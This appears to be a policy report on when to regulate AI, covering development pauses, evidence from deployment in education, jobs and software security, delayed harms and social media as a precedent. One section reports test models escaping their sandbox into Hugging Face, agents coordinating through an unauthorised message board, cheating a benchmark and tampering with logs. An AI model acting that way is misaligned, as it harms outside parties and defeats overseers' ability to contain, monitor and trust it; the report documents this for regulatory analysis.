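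*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when a developer should pause to learn. Its scenario covers the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The developer can pause for 12 months at some point and move the computing power it uses for capability research to safety research. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe in this scenario is 75 percent. The table gives the chance with a pause under different assumptions about how research productivity changes and how well earlier knowledge carries over to the final model.

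| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best time to pause | Risk if the pause comes at the start | Risk if it comes at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At the start | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | At the start | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

If early knowledge keeps its value, the developer should pause at the start, even if research later becomes three times as productive. Waiting to pause is noticeably better only if research becomes more productive and old knowledge also loses its value, and then it lowers the risk by just three percentage points.

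The gain is small because later knowledge cannot reduce the risk from earlier models. If the developer waits until month 9.2, it goes nine months without the protection an early pause would have given. Waiting adds little risk at first because the early models in the scenario are not very dangerous, but three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. If productivity stays the same and the knowledge lasts, a pause that begins after month 16.7 raises the risk, because by then the developer is learning while it operates a very dangerous model, and it has little development left to make safer.

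A regulator who also limits the risk in any one month has fewer dates on which to start a pause. Under the assumptions in the last row, and with a limit equivalent to about a 14 percent chance of catastrophe a month, only a pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 works. An earlier pause produces too little knowledge of lasting value, and by the time a later one starts, development has already exceeded the limit. The regulator would have to recognise this period of just over two months before it ended. These figures all depend on one set of judgments about the danger, but the regulator would face the same difficulty under others, because the best time to learn from a dangerous model may be shortly before it is too late.

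### The break-in at Hugging Face

In Gans's model, learning in the laboratory harms nobody. But in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how they escaped the company's control. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. They found a previously unknown software flaw and began to break out of their isolated test environment on July 9.

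Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated through an unauthorised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

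The test, ExploitGym, evaluated cybersecurity skills. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the *Brief independent investigation*, explains that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and even tried to tamper with the logs. A test of capability produced striking evidence about behaviour before the prototype was widely deployed, but some of the harm fell on a company that was not running the test.

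A legislature that postpones limits on AI until test results arrive still has to decide how developers may run the tests. It could require them to isolate dangerous evaluations properly, watch for agents communicating with one another, and report any escape. Those duties would have to begin before release, because a law that covered only released models would not have applied to the prototype.

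## Evidence from deployment

Economic Policy lists disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real use. Students and employers have used AI chatbots for the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which is long enough to check how much regulators can learn from such use.

### What only real use can show

Real use covers far more situations than any test. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10 million conversations, testers will probably miss it, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such answers daily.

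Real users also include people who want to do harm. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's analysts found hackers getting better at using AI to examine patches, the updates that fix software flaws. A patch shows where the flaw was, so an attacker can break into computers that don't have it yet.

Ordinary users change their habits when they have a new tool. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an online mathematics platform. Some of the platform's practice problems were text that students could easily paste into a chatbot, while others relied on graphs and were harder to copy. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. In supervised exams, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems.

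AI's effects on markets and institutions depend on how large numbers of people respond to one another. A company can test whether a coding assistant saves its programmers time, but it cannot learn from the same test whether software firms will respond by hiring fewer graduates or by taking on more projects.

### From use to an estimate

Deployment helps a regulator only if someone notices and records a harm, an investigator then traces it to AI, and an analyst then calculates a rate from the cases.

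| Step | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From use to harm | The harm appears while a rule could still help | It takes years to appear, or is so rare that it has not happened yet |
| From harm to record | Somebody notices the harm and reports it | Victims do not know or do not complain, or a company keeps the incident to itself |
| From record to attribution | Somebody can estimate what would have happened without AI | Other possible causes changed at the same time |
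| From attribution to estimate | Analysts know the number of uses and keep the same definitions | Nobody publishes the number of uses, or the model changes |

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose AI-assisted fraud harms 1,000 people in a year. If half of them notice, a fifth of those report it, and investigators can trace AI's part in half of the reports, the regulator sees 50 cases. If victims become twice as willing to report next year, the regulator will see 100 cases even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

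### Education

Stanford's collection of research on AI in education held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. Walker and colleagues judged that 52 of them, about 3 percent, gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers in the latest round, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which compare groups that researchers did not assign at random, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard. An AI model did the first screening and may have discarded some sound studies.

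Across the 52 papers, students tended to learn more when AI explained material to them than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the ideas in it. Some studies found gains that lasted between three days and a week, but researchers do not yet know whether they last longer, which is what matters most to schools.

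Most of the 52 papers were randomised trials, so this knowledge came mainly from experimentation. The mathematics platform is an exception, because its researchers learned from ordinary use. They could do so only because some of the problems happened to be hard to paste into a chatbot and could be compared with the rest.

Many weaker studies together can still mislead. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that each combined the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 reached a positive result, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. A lawmaker who relied on any of these papers would have been reassured.

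### Work

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The total excludes hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled after people leave.

Companies' explanations for layoffs can also change much faster than the technology. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October, a drop of 97 percent in five months. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argues that AI has been a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. Some companies may also cut staff to pay for AI, which would make AI a cause of the layoffs even if it did none of the laid-off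 workers' tasks.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment using monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers. It ranks occupations by exposure, or how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, which layoff counts don't include.

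Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT's release. The gap is also larger in their sample than in national surveys.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) come closer to testing the cause, because they know who actually used AI. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how chatbot adopters and non-adopters fared before and after chatbots arrived, and ruled out average effects of more than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had also declined in Denmark, but firms that adopted chatbots did not account for the decline.

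The Danish comparison is better evidence about cause than the US payroll records, but its data end earlier, in December 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now. It would also miss firms that stopped hiring juniors because they expected to adopt AI later.

Later studies have not settled the question. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026) used records from 41 countries to study foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI. The share of junior staff at these affiliates fell, but mainly because the number of senior staff rose. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that firms that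 used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

A slow effect can look the same as no effect for years. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) makes this point about US industry payrolls, which showed no decline linked to AI exposure up to early 2026. If AI is gradually replacing workers, the effect should appear first in the hiring of newcomers, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap. The evidence so far makes sudden mass unemployment before mid-2026 very unlikely. It also shows that young people are getting fewer jobs in exposed occupations, but it doesn't show how much of this decline is due to AI.

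Attributing effects to AI may become harder as it spreads, because researchers need people who do not use it for comparison. At Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had already used them at work. A simple comparison of users with non-users is most precise when half of people use AI, because the information it provides is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the share who use it. To match that precision, a study needs 2.8 times as many people when 90 percent use AI, and about 25 times as many when 99 percent do. In Gans's model, by contrast, wider adoption always makes the planner more likely to discover the harm.

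### Software security

Security researchers keep much better records. They and software companies register flaws in a public catalogue, which gives each one a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

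Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other causes, including organisations clearing backlogs of unregistered flaws. Reporting habits also affect the totals. The developers of the Linux operating system's core, for instance, register almost any bug fix that might affect security. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks down the totals by the organisation that reported each flaw.

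Bressers's estimate is an expert judgment, because direct evidence of AI's role in discovery covers far fewer flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) credits AI-assisted discovery with 1,061. Many discoveries take a long time to enter the catalogue, if they ever do. By the time of VulnCheck's report, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but only 126 had led to published entries.

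VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. But if the total number of flaws doubles while that share stays the same, attackers are exploiting twice as many. For 2025, VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws, according to CyberScoop, while Google counted 127. Google had already counted 141 by August 2026, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher than in 2025. Google itself puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100 percent, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026).

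The totals do not even show whether AI has made software safer overall, because attackers might use a newly registered flaw, but the software's maker can also now fix it. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). A regulator would also need to know how much damage the flaws cause, because the totals count a flaw that lets criminals into one company the same as one that lets them into a thousand.

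### Incident databases

Several organisations have tried to keep similar records for AI in general. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, takes public submissions, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that scans news articles automatically. Both rely heavily on journalists to report incidents.

Journalists prefer to cover new kinds of incidents. The first lawyers to cite court cases that a chatbot had invented made headlines around the world, but later ones attract much less attention. The number of recorded incidents can therefore fall while a harm becomes more common. Incident databases also miss cases that nobody connects with AI. For example, a bank's software may reject a loan application, and the applicant never learns how the bank decided. Coverage is thinner in countries with few reporters,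 and companies keep some incidents to themselves.

A count of incidents does not show how frequent they are unless we also know how many times the model was used. Ten serious accidents would be alarming for a model with a thousand users, but might be a good record for one with a billion.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two databases. Suppose one holds 200 incidents and the other holds 150, with 60 in both. The second contains 30 percent of the incidents in the first (60 ÷ 200). If it contains the same share of all incidents, there are about 500 (150 ÷ 0.3), and 210 are in neither database. This works only if cases enter the two databases independently. If both depend on the same newspapers, they might share 120 cases, and the estimate would fall to 250 even though the number of incidents was the same.

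Databases are more useful for showing that something can happen at all. One well-documented case can be enough for a developer to fix a fault or a regulator to open an investigation, even if nobody knows how common the fault is.

### What a quiet record proves

Sometimes no database contains a case of a feared harm. This is more reassuring if the harm has had many chances to occur.

If each trial causes harm with probability p, the chance that n independent trials cause no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n trials without harm, a regulator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. If a million people each use a medical chatbot for a year and none suffers a serious injury from its advice, the yearly rate of such injuries is probably below 3 per million users.

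That calculation assumes that every injury would have been recorded. If only a share q of injuries are recorded, the upper bound rises to 3/(qn), which is 30 in a million if one in ten is recorded. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but a million users of the same model share its faults, and a single update or news event could trigger the same mistake for many of them on the same day.

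For a worldwide catastrophe, each year counts as at most one trial. Billions of harmless conversations about recipes and spreadsheets don't add to the count, because they aren't attempts to start a pandemic. The 3/n rule is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53 percent a year after four years without a catastrophe and 26 percent after ten. The bound would fall to 1 percent after about 300 such years.

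A regulator who starts with a prior learns just as slowly, like the planner in Gerlagh and Liski's climate model. Suppose there are even odds between a risk of 1 percent a year and no risk at all. If the risk is real, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, and if there is no risk it is 1. The posterior probability that the risk is real is therefore

0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 1) ≈ 47.5 percent.

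Years without a catastrophe are much better evidence against large risks than against small ones. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI poses a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and otherwise it poses none. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the first probability by only 2.5 percentage points, and lowering it to 25 percent would take about 110 years. If the possible risk were 20 percent a year instead, ten years would lower its probability from 50 to about 10 percent.

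Even this inference holds only if the risk stays the same from year to year. But ten quiet years of AI would cover many different systems, most of them weaker than the current one. Suppose that the risk, if there is one, doubles every year and reaches 1 percent in the tenth. The earlier years would then be nearly safe even if the risk is real, so ten quiet years lower the probability that it is real only from 50 percent to about 49.5 percent. The risk in the eleventh year would be 2 percent if it is real, so the regulator should expect about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe that year, more than in any earlier year.

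Experience with old models still has some value, because new models often share their training methods, safeguards and uses. But to rely on it, a regulator needs a reason to think that the relevant danger has not changed. That is easier to show for a chatbot's arithmetic errors than for its ability to help design a weapon.

### Which harms deployment reveals

Regulators can learn most from deployment about harms that are frequent, appear quickly and are easy to trace to AI.

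| Harm | Frequent? | Quick to appear? | Easy to trace to AI? | What regulators can expect to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant deletes users' files | Yes | Yes | Yes | A failure rate within weeks, if they can see the number of uses |
| Attackers exploit software flaws | Yes | Often | Seldom | The trend in attacks, but not AI's share of it |
| Students learn less | Possibly | No | Only with a comparison group | Short-term effects, mostly from trials |
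| Firms hire fewer young people | Yes | No | Seldom | A pattern with a disputed cause |
| AI helps cause a catastrophe | No | Unknown | Perhaps | Very little before the first case |

The argument for waiting to learn from deployment is strongest for faults like the one in the top row. Developers can often fix such faults quickly, and evidence about a model arrives while people are still using it. Even for these faults, regulators need to know about the failures and the number of uses.

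More years of use will not be enough to measure diffuse harms, such as weaker learning or lost jobs, unless researchers also know who used AI and have a suitable comparison group. A government that plans to wait for evidence of these harms would do better to fund surveys and trials before almost everyone has adopted AI. Larger surveys and longer periods without incident are unlikely to help much in assessing the risk of a rare catastrophe. The first clear evidence of that risk from deployment may be the catastrophe itself, so a legislature that postpones regulating it has to rely on laboratory evidence or on warnings from smaller accidents.

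## Harm that appears after a delay

So far, this report has assumed that if a year passes without a catastrophe, AI did not cause one that year. But some harms take years to appear, so AI may already have caused harm that nobody can see yet. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) work out what a planner should believe and do in that situation. They write about climate change and pandemics, and only part of their model applies to AI.

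### The legacy of past steps

The planner in the model controls a stock, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or the number of people with a virus. If the stock rises above a threshold, it triggers a catastrophe, such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet or the collapse of a health system. The planner doesn't know where the threshold is. The planner also can't tell when the stock crosses it, because the catastrophe occurs only after a random delay.

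Each time the stock reaches a new high, the planner runs an experiment whose result may arrive years later. Liski and Salanié define the "legacy of the past" as the probability, given that no catastrophe has occurred yet, that past experiments have already triggered one.

Suppose that releasing a new kind of AI system has a 20 percent chance of triggering some harm, and that a triggered harm takes five years on average to appear. The delay is exponential, so a harm that is still hidden is as likely to appear next month as in any later month it reaches. After t quiet years, the legacy is

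0.2 × e^(−t/5) ÷ [0.2 × e^(−t/5) + 0.8].

If the initial probability that a harm has been triggered is 20 percent, six months without visible harm lower it only to 18.4 percent, because a triggered harm would have had a 90 percent chance of staying hidden that long. Five years without visible harm lower it to 8.4 percent.

Suppose that developers keep taking such steps, and that each step has a 20 percent chance of triggering the harm if no earlier step has triggered it. The table shows the legacy just after a step, assuming no harm has appeared.

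| Time between steps | After step 2 | After step 4 | After step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all at once) | 36% | 59% | 89% |
| Six months | 35% | 55% | 82% |
| One year | 34% | 51% | 74% |
| Five years | 27% | 31% | 32% |

With a step every six months, less of the legacy disappears between steps than the next step adds. The legacy levels off only if the steps are more than about 13 months apart. Even with two years between steps, it levels off at 61 percent.

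If the steps are six months apart, there is a 60 percent chance that no harm appears in the four and a half years between the first step and the tenth.

A real regulator would not be sure that each step carries a 20 percent risk, and a long record without visible harm is some evidence that it doesn't. But suppose the regulator starts out thinking this risk and no risk are equally likely. After ten steps at six-month intervals with no visible harm, the regulator should still see a 38 percent chance that the steps are dangerous, and a 31 percent chance that one has already caused harm that has not yet appeared.

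The length of the delay matters just as much. If a triggered harm takes 50 years on average to appear, five years without it lower the probability that it has already been triggered only from 20 percent to 18.4 percent. If the harm always takes at least three years to appear, the first three years without it provide no evidence. Liski and Salanié chose the exponential delay because it keeps the mathematics manageable, but it is an optimistic assumption about how much one can learn early on.

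### Older models without a hidden catastrophe

Many earlier models leave out this uncertainty by assuming that the catastrophe occurs, or at least becomes visible, as soon as the stock crosses the threshold. In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), for instance, the policymaker learns that there are no thresholds at the levels the climate has already reached. Under that assumption, the legacy in the AI example would fall from 20 percent to zero as soon as a step was quiet.

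In *Accounting for global warming risks*, Tsur and Zemel found that for a planner who doesn't know the threshold, there may be a range of pollution levels at which it is best to stay put. When harm appears without delay, the current level is safe, so there is no reason to retreat from it, but going further would risk a catastrophe. Gans's model of AI adoption also has no delay, since full adoption always reveals any harm before the next decision.

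Other models assume the opposite, that a catastrophe will eventually happen. The planner can postpone it or reduce the damage, but learns nothing from a year without one. Liski and Salanié point out that these models amount to a legacy of 100 percent, while those without a delay have a legacy of zero.

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, independently developed a model in which nobody sees the stock cross the threshold. They stress that two histories can lead to the same stock but justify different beliefs. Survival is good evidence that the threshold has not been crossed if the stock rose long ago and has stayed level since, but it is hardly any evidence if the stock rose sharply last year.

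The planner becomes more careful after good news, because a planner who thinks the threshold is probably still ahead has reason to avoid crossing it. One who is almost sure of having crossed it has little reason to hold back.

### Going further or cutting back

A higher legacy can be a reason to go further or a reason to retreat, depending on how the damage varies with the stock. Let π be the legacy, D the damage from a catastrophe, D′ the extra damage for each additional unit of stock, and ρ the chance per unit that a small increase triggers a catastrophe if nothing has done so yet. The expected cost of a small increase, per unit, is

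k × [(1 − π) × ρD + π × D′],

where k is a discount for the delay. If no catastrophe is on its way, the increase may trigger one and cause the whole damage D. If one is already on its way, the increase can't trigger it again and only makes it worse, by D′.

Suppose the damage is 100, one more unit of stock has a 1 percent chance of triggering it, and k is 1. With no legacy, the expected harm from that unit is 1. If the unit would add only 0.2 to the damage, a legacy of 50 percent lowers the unit's expected harm to 0.6, so the planner has more reason to continue. If the unit would add 3, the same legacy raises its expected harm to 2.

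To separate the two cases exactly, Liski and Salanié compare two levels of the stock. Q_E is the level at which the planner would stop experimenting if sure that nothing had gone wrong so far. Q_D is the level the planner would aim for if sure that a catastrophe was coming. They prove a theorem for each ordering:

- If Q_D is above Q_E, cutting back would do little to reduce the damage. Starting from a low level, the planner never lowers the stock, and a higher legacy at the time of stopping goes with a higher final level. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, since the planner takes the benefits while they last.
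- If Q_D is below Q_E, the damage rises steeply with the stock. A planner with a high enough legacy cuts back first, so that the catastrophe will do less damage if it comes. As quiet years pass, the legacy shrinks and the planner raises the stock again. The final level does not depend on the legacy, provided the planner stays below the level that would be best if catastrophes were impossible and does not go so far that a catastrophe is certain.

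Their pandemic model shows both patterns. In one simulation, the planner weights economic activity heavily, and infections rise to a level between 50 (Q_E) and 110 (Q_D). A higher legacy leads to more infections. In another, where deaths count for more, the planner starts with 230 infections and imposes a complete lockdown. If the health system survives, the planner gradually lets infections return to 230. A higher initial legacy makes the lockdown longer.

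Liski and Salanié suggest that such beliefs might explain why Sweden had looser Covid-19 rules than Finland and Norway, since Sweden's state epidemiologist thought the virus could not be contained. This interpretation was made after the fact and does not rule out other differences between the countries as the cause.

The delay also gives the planner a reason to go further, because later damage counts for less. At a discount rate of 3 percent, k is 0.87 if the average delay is five years and 0.4 if it is 50. Someone who thinks harm to later generations should count in full would reject this part of the argument for continuing.

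### Delayed harm from AI

Open-weight models resemble the model's hidden trigger because someone may work out how to misuse one only years after its release, and nobody can recall it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Bengio and colleagues add that developers can't guarantee users will install a fix.

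A period without catastrophic misuse is evidence of safety, though weak evidence about the newest models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) therefore go slightly too far in *Beyond the Binary* when they write that the absence of such misuse so far should not be mistaken for evidence of safety. The evidence is weaker still if people fail to recognise the harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that developers of open-weight models can't monitor how people use them or trace misuse to its source. If investigators would recognise only half of the harms that appear, five years without recognised harm lower the legacy in the example to 14.6 percent instead of 8.4 percent.

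Even if dangerous models are already public, a more capable one could make an attack worse or make a different attack possible, so a high legacy from old releases is a poor argument for new ones. The view that one more release makes little difference is the fatalism of Liski and Salanié's first case, and it is reasonable only if another release would add little to the damage. Their model also allows just one catastrophe.

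Governments cannot start by cutting back open-weight models that are already in circulation, so they would have to limit the damage in other ways, such as by fixing vulnerable software or stockpiling medical supplies.

Loss of skill may be another delayed harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors get worse at working without AI after using it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 percent of those done without AI in the three months after.

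The study had no comparison group, so something else, such as a change in the patients, could have caused the drop. But if AI caused it, the doctors' skills declined within months. It may take much longer to notice that trainees never acquired a skill, because experienced colleagues can cover for them until those colleagues retire.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how this could happen across an economy. Beginners learn practical skills by working alongside experts. Automating entry-level work raises output immediately, but it can slow later growth if it moves beginners away from the most productive experts. Growth can slow even if the number of entry-level jobs does not fall, so the harm might not show up in the employment figures that economists now watch.

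Institutions may also come to depend on AI. A benefits office that dismisses the staff who can check claims by hand may work well for years, until its AI system fails or the supplier withdraws it. The damage would increase with the number of offices that had dismissed these staff. An office can rehire staff while some people still remember how to do the work. This resembles the case in which the planner should cut back first and expand again later.

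Liski and Salanié's model fits some kinds of dependence badly, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could gradually and permanently lose power without any single catastrophe. In that case, there would be no threshold to cross and no moment when the harm appeared. A regulator would need to measure the trend, for example by checking each year how many decisions officials could still make without AI.

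### Learning per month and learning per step

Whether slower AI development would give regulators better evidence depends on whether the evidence comes with each new model or with time. Testers get a set of results for each new model, however far apart the models are, so test results are mostly learning per step. News that an earlier release has caused harm is learning per month, because it can arrive even if developers build no new models.

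If a developer releases one model a year instead of two, testers learn much the same things from each model, but later, unless they use the extra time to test more thoroughly. Slower adoption also postpones evidence from use, because halving the number of conversations per day doubles the average wait for a rare failure.

If learning accumulates with time, a slower pace provides more evidence before each decision, but the interval between steps has to be long enough for the harm to appear. In the example, a harm triggered by one step has about a 10 percent chance of appearing before the next if the steps are six months apart, 18 percent if they are a year apart, and 63 percent if they are five years apart. Developers would have to wait about three and a half years for an even chance of seeing the harm before the next step.

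Some side effects become visible only after a technology has been used at a large scale for long enough. A year with a few thousand users followed by a week with a billion may not reveal what a year with a billion users would. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for such delays and propose speed limits for this kind of uncertainty.

Even good evidence about earlier steps may not make the next one safer. In the example, if no earlier step has triggered the harm, the next one has a 20 percent chance of doing so, regardless of how long developers waited. Slowing down therefore helps mainly if society can stop or prepare when an early harm appears, or if the damage would be smaller at that stage. It can also help if successive models may share the same fault, because an old model's record is then evidence about the new one.

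Waiting adds risk if the systems already in use are dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates "state hazard", which builds up every month a model is in operation, from "step hazard", which comes from developing a stronger one. Suppose each contributes 0.1 to the total hazard during development, which gives an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. If development takes twice as long and nobody uses the extra time to make the systems safer, the state hazard doubles while the step hazard stays the same, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 26 percent.

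Developers keep releasing systems while a rule is postponed, so the delay does not provide the pause in releases needed to learn about them by waiting. If new systems come out every six months, a legislature that waits five years will still know very little about the newest ones, although it will know a good deal about the oldest.

Regulators can also learn faster by looking for early signs of harm. They could test how well doctors work without AI, or have a benefits office process claims by hand for a week. Suppose such checks reveal a triggered harm after one year on average instead of five. With a step every six months, the legacy after ten quiet steps would be 49 percent instead of 82. That is still high, but regulators would also be more likely to find a harm in time to limit the damage.

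## Social media as a precedent for learning from deployment

Social media offers about two decades of evidence on the claim that a technology's harms become visible once enough people use it. The American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* reports that the share of US adults using social media rose from 5 percent in 2005 to 79 percent in 2019. Researchers still disagree about how social media has affected young people's mental health.

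| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 to 2006 | Facebook spreads through US colleges, then opens to the public |
| 2011 | US paediatricians warn of "Facebook depression" |
| 2017 | A public argument begins over whether smartphones are making teenagers depressed |
| 2020 | Economists publish a large trial that paid people to leave Facebook |
| 2021 | A former employee discloses Facebook's internal research on teenagers |
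| 2022 | Economists publish a study of Facebook's arrival at colleges |
| 2024 | Australia passes a law setting a minimum age of 16 for accounts |
| December 2025 | The Australian law takes effect |
| June 2026 | The UK government announces a similar plan |

### Large surveys and the dispute over them

The psychologist Jean Twenge noticed that depression among US teenagers began to rise around 2012, about when a majority of Americans first owned smartphones. She and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt have since argued that social media caused much of the rise, particularly among girls. But many other things changed in those years, so researchers used surveys to check whether the teenagers who spent the most time online were also the unhappiest.

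These surveys are so large that almost any pattern in them passes the usual test of statistical significance. With 355,358 respondents, a correlation of 0.0033 would pass, although it would explain only about 0.001% of the differences in well-being. Analysts must also choose which questions measure well-being and which other differences between teenagers to adjust for, so they can reach opposite conclusions from the same answers.

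Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski responded by running the analysis in every way they considered defensible, a method called specification curve analysis. Orben describes the method and the result in *Improving Transparency*. Across three datasets with 355,358 respondents in total, technology use was associated with slightly lower well-being, but it explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Orben judged the effects probably too small to justify changing policy.

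Twenge and Haidt replied that the analysis combined social media with television and other screen use, and girls with boys. They put the correlation for girls' social media use alone at up to about 0.2, which would explain ten times as much of the variation. Neither figure establishes causation, and adding more respondents would not have solved this problem, because unhappiness may itself lead teenagers to spend more time online.

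### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened to some colleges earlier than others, which created a natural experiment. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates Facebook opened to 775 colleges with an existing survey of students' health at many colleges. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at colleges that had not.

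Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which Braghieri and colleagues estimate is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. More students also reported that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. Based on the data, the most likely explanation was that students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

The study is stronger evidence of causation than the surveys, because students did not choose when their college gained access. But it cannot show how TikTok affects a 13-year-old, because the students were mostly adults using a website that had no phone app and, until September 2006, no news feed.

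The study's timing matters for the argument about delaying regulation. The colleges had gained access and the students had answered the survey by 2006, but this analysis of the evidence from deployment was not published until 2022, about 16 years later.

### Paying people to leave

Researchers can also create the comparison on purpose by running a trial. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and co-authors recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then paid a random selection of the 61 percent who would accept less than $102 to deactivate. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports that deactivation improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, freed about an hour a day, and reduced people's knowledge of the news.

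Allcott and a larger group ran two more trials before the 2020 election, this time in cooperation with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. About 35,000 users took part. The results on emotional state came out in 2025. Users who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better than those who left for one week, and the gain from leaving Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations.

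Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments also found an average effect of about 0.09, but could not rule out zero. Some of those experiments lasted only a few days, when people may miss social media more than they benefit from quitting it. Participants also know that they have quit, so those who expect to feel better may report that they do. Most participants in this research were adults, while the new laws are about children.

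### Why trials on individuals can mislead

A student who leaves TikTok for a month as part of a trial is cut off from friends who still use it. The trial measures how students fare without TikTok while their friends remain on it, but a government considering a ban wants to know how they would fare if their friends had left too.

Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors measured the difference in experiments with more than 1,000 US college students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

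Compared with a campus where nobody uses TikTok, the average student is $28 worse off when everybody uses it, and a student who quits while everyone else stays is $87 worse off. Quitting alone therefore leaves a student $59 worse off than staying, so each student has a good reason to stay, even though the average student would prefer that nobody used TikTok. An economist who looked only at the $59 would conclude that TikTok benefits its users.

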